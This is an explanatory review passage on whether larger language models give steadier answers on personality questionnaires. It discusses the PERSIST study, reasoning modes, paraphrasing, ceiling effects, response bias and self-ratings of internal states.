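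Tosato and colleagues also tested the effect of conversation history by giving paraphrased items with and without the earlier exchanges. History made the models below 50B much less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Across all 23 models, size and the change in variability correlated at −0.51 (p = 0.013), so this pattern doesn't depend entirely on the four largest. An earlier workshop study by Tosato, Hegazy and colleagues, in *LLMs and Personalities*, found that history increased variation. In that study, larger models were more consistent for most assigned characters, but the trend varied greatly by trait and character.

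A large model may use its earlier answers to keep to one profile, while a small model may be swayed by something superficial, such as the last number it wrote. Correlating each answer with the one before it would help test this. If small models tend to repeat the previous number regardless of what the next item is about, reordering the items will change many of their answers.

### Reasoning and adapted items

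Larger models often come with a reasoning mode. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more, not less, with reasoning, and more again with greater reasoning effort. They tested Qwen3 and two Claude models with reasoning on and off, compared DeepSeek V3 with its reasoning counterpart R1, and ran two OpenAI open models at three levels of reasoning effort, all at a temperature of 0.6. The probability of the chosen answer also rose with reasoning in most of the models where it could be measured.

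These two results are compatible if different runs produce different arguments. Suppose a model without reasoning gives "4" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 0.91 and 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.29. Now suppose that with reasoning, 60% of runs produce an argument that makes "4" nearly certain, and 40% produce one that makes "5" nearly certain. The model is more confident in each run, but the standard deviation across runs rises to 0.49.

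Reasoning can still reduce other problems. In Huang's moral dilemmas, it removed most of the bias that the form of the question caused in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that reasoning made models more consistent across paraphrases of questions with a correct answer. Different arguments can lead to the same answer on such questions, but an item like "Is talkative" has no correct answer for them to converge on.

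PERSIST also included items adapted to language models, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue". The adapted items were no steadier than the originals (p = 0.286), and in the preprint they were significantly less steady. Items about human life are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the variation. However, Tosato and colleagues describe the adaptation as preliminary, and it left some awkward items unchanged, including "People who mess with me always regret it".

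### Paraphrases in the largest models

Tosato and colleagues compared the variation in models' answers from paraphrasing the items with the variation from reordering the original ones. Qwen3 235B wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50B parameters (p < 0.01), but there was no significant difference in the 19 smaller models.

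Wording may still affect small models, but their answers may already vary so much that the effect is hard to see. When two independent influences act on an answer, their variances add, but PERSIST compares standard deviations. In the invented example below, paraphrasing adds a variance of 0.09 to each model's answers.

| | Standard deviation from order | With paraphrasing added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
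| Small model | 0.90 | √(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Large model | 0.30 | √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42 | 0.12 |

The increase is more than twice as large in the steadier model, even though the two models are equally sensitive to wording. This explanation is plausible because conversation history added a great deal of variation to the small models' answers. Tosato and colleagues could test it with data they already have by comparing the models without history, since item order would then have no effect.

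Alternatively, large models may respond to finer differences in meaning. "Worries a lot" and "is often anxious" are close, but a careful respondent might agree with one slightly more than the other. If so, a given paraphrase should shift several large models' answers in the same direction, and people who compare the two sentences should notice the difference. If the direction varies from model to model, the changes look more like error.

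*Same Question, Different Answers* offers some indirect evidence that sensitivity does not generally increase with model size. It tested six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, with and without reasoning, and the larger ones were more consistent across paraphrases. But its questions had correct answers, which larger models know more often, and its largest model is smaller than the 50B at which the effect appeared in PERSIST.

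The effect may not extend to other large models. The preprint's test of the large models used 284 data points, 71 items for each of four models, and answers from one model aren't independent evidence about other large models. If paraphrasing had no consistent effect and each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, all four would shift in the same direction one time in eight.

One of the four large models, Qwen3 235B, also wrote the paraphrases and may react unusually to its own phrasing. It would be grouped with the smaller models if size were measured by active parameters. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the effect of paraphrasing was 0.39 and not quite significant (p = 0.067). The results also changed between versions of the paper, as paraphrasing significantly *reduced* variation in the smaller models in the preprint. It would be sensible to repeat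 the test on a dozen or more large models, using paraphrases written by people.

### Extreme scores and the ceiling effect

Larger models in PERSIST also gave more favourable answers about themselves. They scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Some scores were more extreme than those usually found in people.

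Extreme scores can make a model look steadier than it is, because its answers have less room to move. Suppose reordering the items shifts two models' underlying leanings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each model picks the option nearest its leaning. The first model, with an average leaning of 4.0, answers 3, 4 or 5, and its answers have a standard deviation of 0.56. The second, with an average leaning of 5.2, above the scale's maximum of 5, answers 5 in 92% of orders, and its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.27. The second model looks twice as stable, even though reordering affects both models' leanings equally.

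Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling effect may explain part of the trend. They could estimate how much by comparing small and large models only on items where their average answers are similar, preferably near the middle of the scale. Greater certainty in larger models doesn't seem to explain the trend, because the average probability of the chosen answers wasn't related to model size. Less probable answers did vary more (the correlation between variation and a measure of uncertainty was 0.465), as one would expect when options are almost equally probable.

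The favourable profiles seem to conflict with the results of Meyer and colleagues, whose models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. One likely reason is how the items were presented. Meyer and colleagues started a new conversation for each item, while PERSIST gave all the items in one conversation and first told the model it was taking part in a psychological evaluation. Salecha and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave more desirable answers when it was given more items or told it was being tested.

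The study by Meyer and colleagues also included fewer of the models in which PERSIST found extreme scores, because half of its models had no more than about 7.5B parameters and its largest open models had 70B.

A tendency to disagree with items whatever they say may explain some of the low scores on the dark traits. Only five of the 27 Dark Triad items are reverse-keyed, and none of the nine on Machiavellianism are, so a model that leans one point towards "disagree" on every item scores one point lower on Machiavellianism. But this lean wouldn't generally raise scores on the favourable traits as well, so it can't explain the whole profile. Meyer and colleagues removed such a lean from their trait estimates.

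The way items are presented is the easiest of these explanations to check. Both teams tested models with and without earlier items in the prompt, so they could compare trait scores for models of the same size. If large models' scores move towards the midpoint when each item is presented alone, their favourable profile depends on the earlier items.

### Response bias

Response bias falls only slightly with model size, if at all. Across the 46 open models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the correlation between the strength of the bias and the logarithm of size was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.29 in either direction with 46 models. The 95% interval around −0.25 runs from −0.50 to 0.04, so a moderate decline remains possible, but size explains at most about 6% of the variation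 in bias among these models.

The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Leading commercial models are probably large, but they are likely to have had more post-training too. Meyer and colleagues also restricted open models to valid options but extracted the proprietary models' answers from their written replies.

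Five models each gave the same number for all 300 personality items. Four were small: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, SmolLM3 3B and Ministral 8B. The fifth, TildeOpen, has 30B parameters, so size doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to the items.

A small model that gave the same number throughout PERSIST, regardless of the item, would have a standard deviation of zero. It could therefore appear more stable than a large model whose answers depend on what the items say, so any study of stability and size also needs to report response bias.

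Meyer and colleagues also split their models at 7.5B parameters and found that reverse-keyed items lowered internal consistency almost equally in both groups. The two groups' correlations differed by no more than 0.09 under any prompting condition. Response bias therefore creates false consistency beyond the smallest models, though many models in the "large" group are still small by current standards.

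### Ratings of internal states

In Martorell and Bianchi's study, some properties of the self-ratings improved with model size, but the most important one did not. They examined three Llama models from 1B to 8B and four Gemma models from 1B to 27B, and estimated how each result changed with every doubling of size.

| Result | Llama, per doubling | Gemma, per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings of different states | −0.18 | −0.07 |
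| Difference between self-ratings' links to ratings of the assistant and of the user | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Shift in the probe score caused by the question, in standard deviations | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| How specific a rating was to the probe for its own state | no clear change | −0.03 |

Over the 4.75 doublings from Gemma 1B to 27B, the correlation between ratings of different states fell by about 0.33 (first row). The larger models therefore distinguished more clearly between states such as well-being and focus, which on its own would suggest better discriminant validity. But their ratings did not follow the probe for the named state any more closely relative to the other probes, and the ratings' relationship with the probe score taken before the question didn't improve either.

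A larger model can therefore give more varied and plausible ratings that are no more accurate. With only seven models, the slopes are uncertain. The Llama trend also mixes two releases, because the 1B and 3B models are from version 3.2 and the 8B model is from version 3.1.

### Leading models in late 2026

Companies don't publish parameter counts for most leading models, so any effect of size in those models is an assumption. Product names are a poor substitute, and going by them, the vaccine survey by Huang and Lee gives mixed evidence on whether smaller models are less stable. GPT-5.4-mini was much less repeatable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 3 Flash, whose name also suggests a lighter model, was as repeatable as Claude.

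Newer models looked steadier than GPT-3.5 in the paraphrase test by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. The eight recent models tested by Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave almost the same averages on a paraphrased questionnaire as on the original. On the original, scores varied less between runs of the same model than between models. However, the models differed less from one another than people do, so even small errors could affect their ranking.

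Stability also depends on the questionnaire. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5. Scores on two broad personality questionnaires were very stable across runs and temperatures, while scores on clinical scales varied much more. A trend on one kind of questionnaire may therefore not appear on another.

Companies that train language models could test the effect of size by training several sizes of one model on the same data, giving them the same post-training, and asking each the same balanced items in several wordings.
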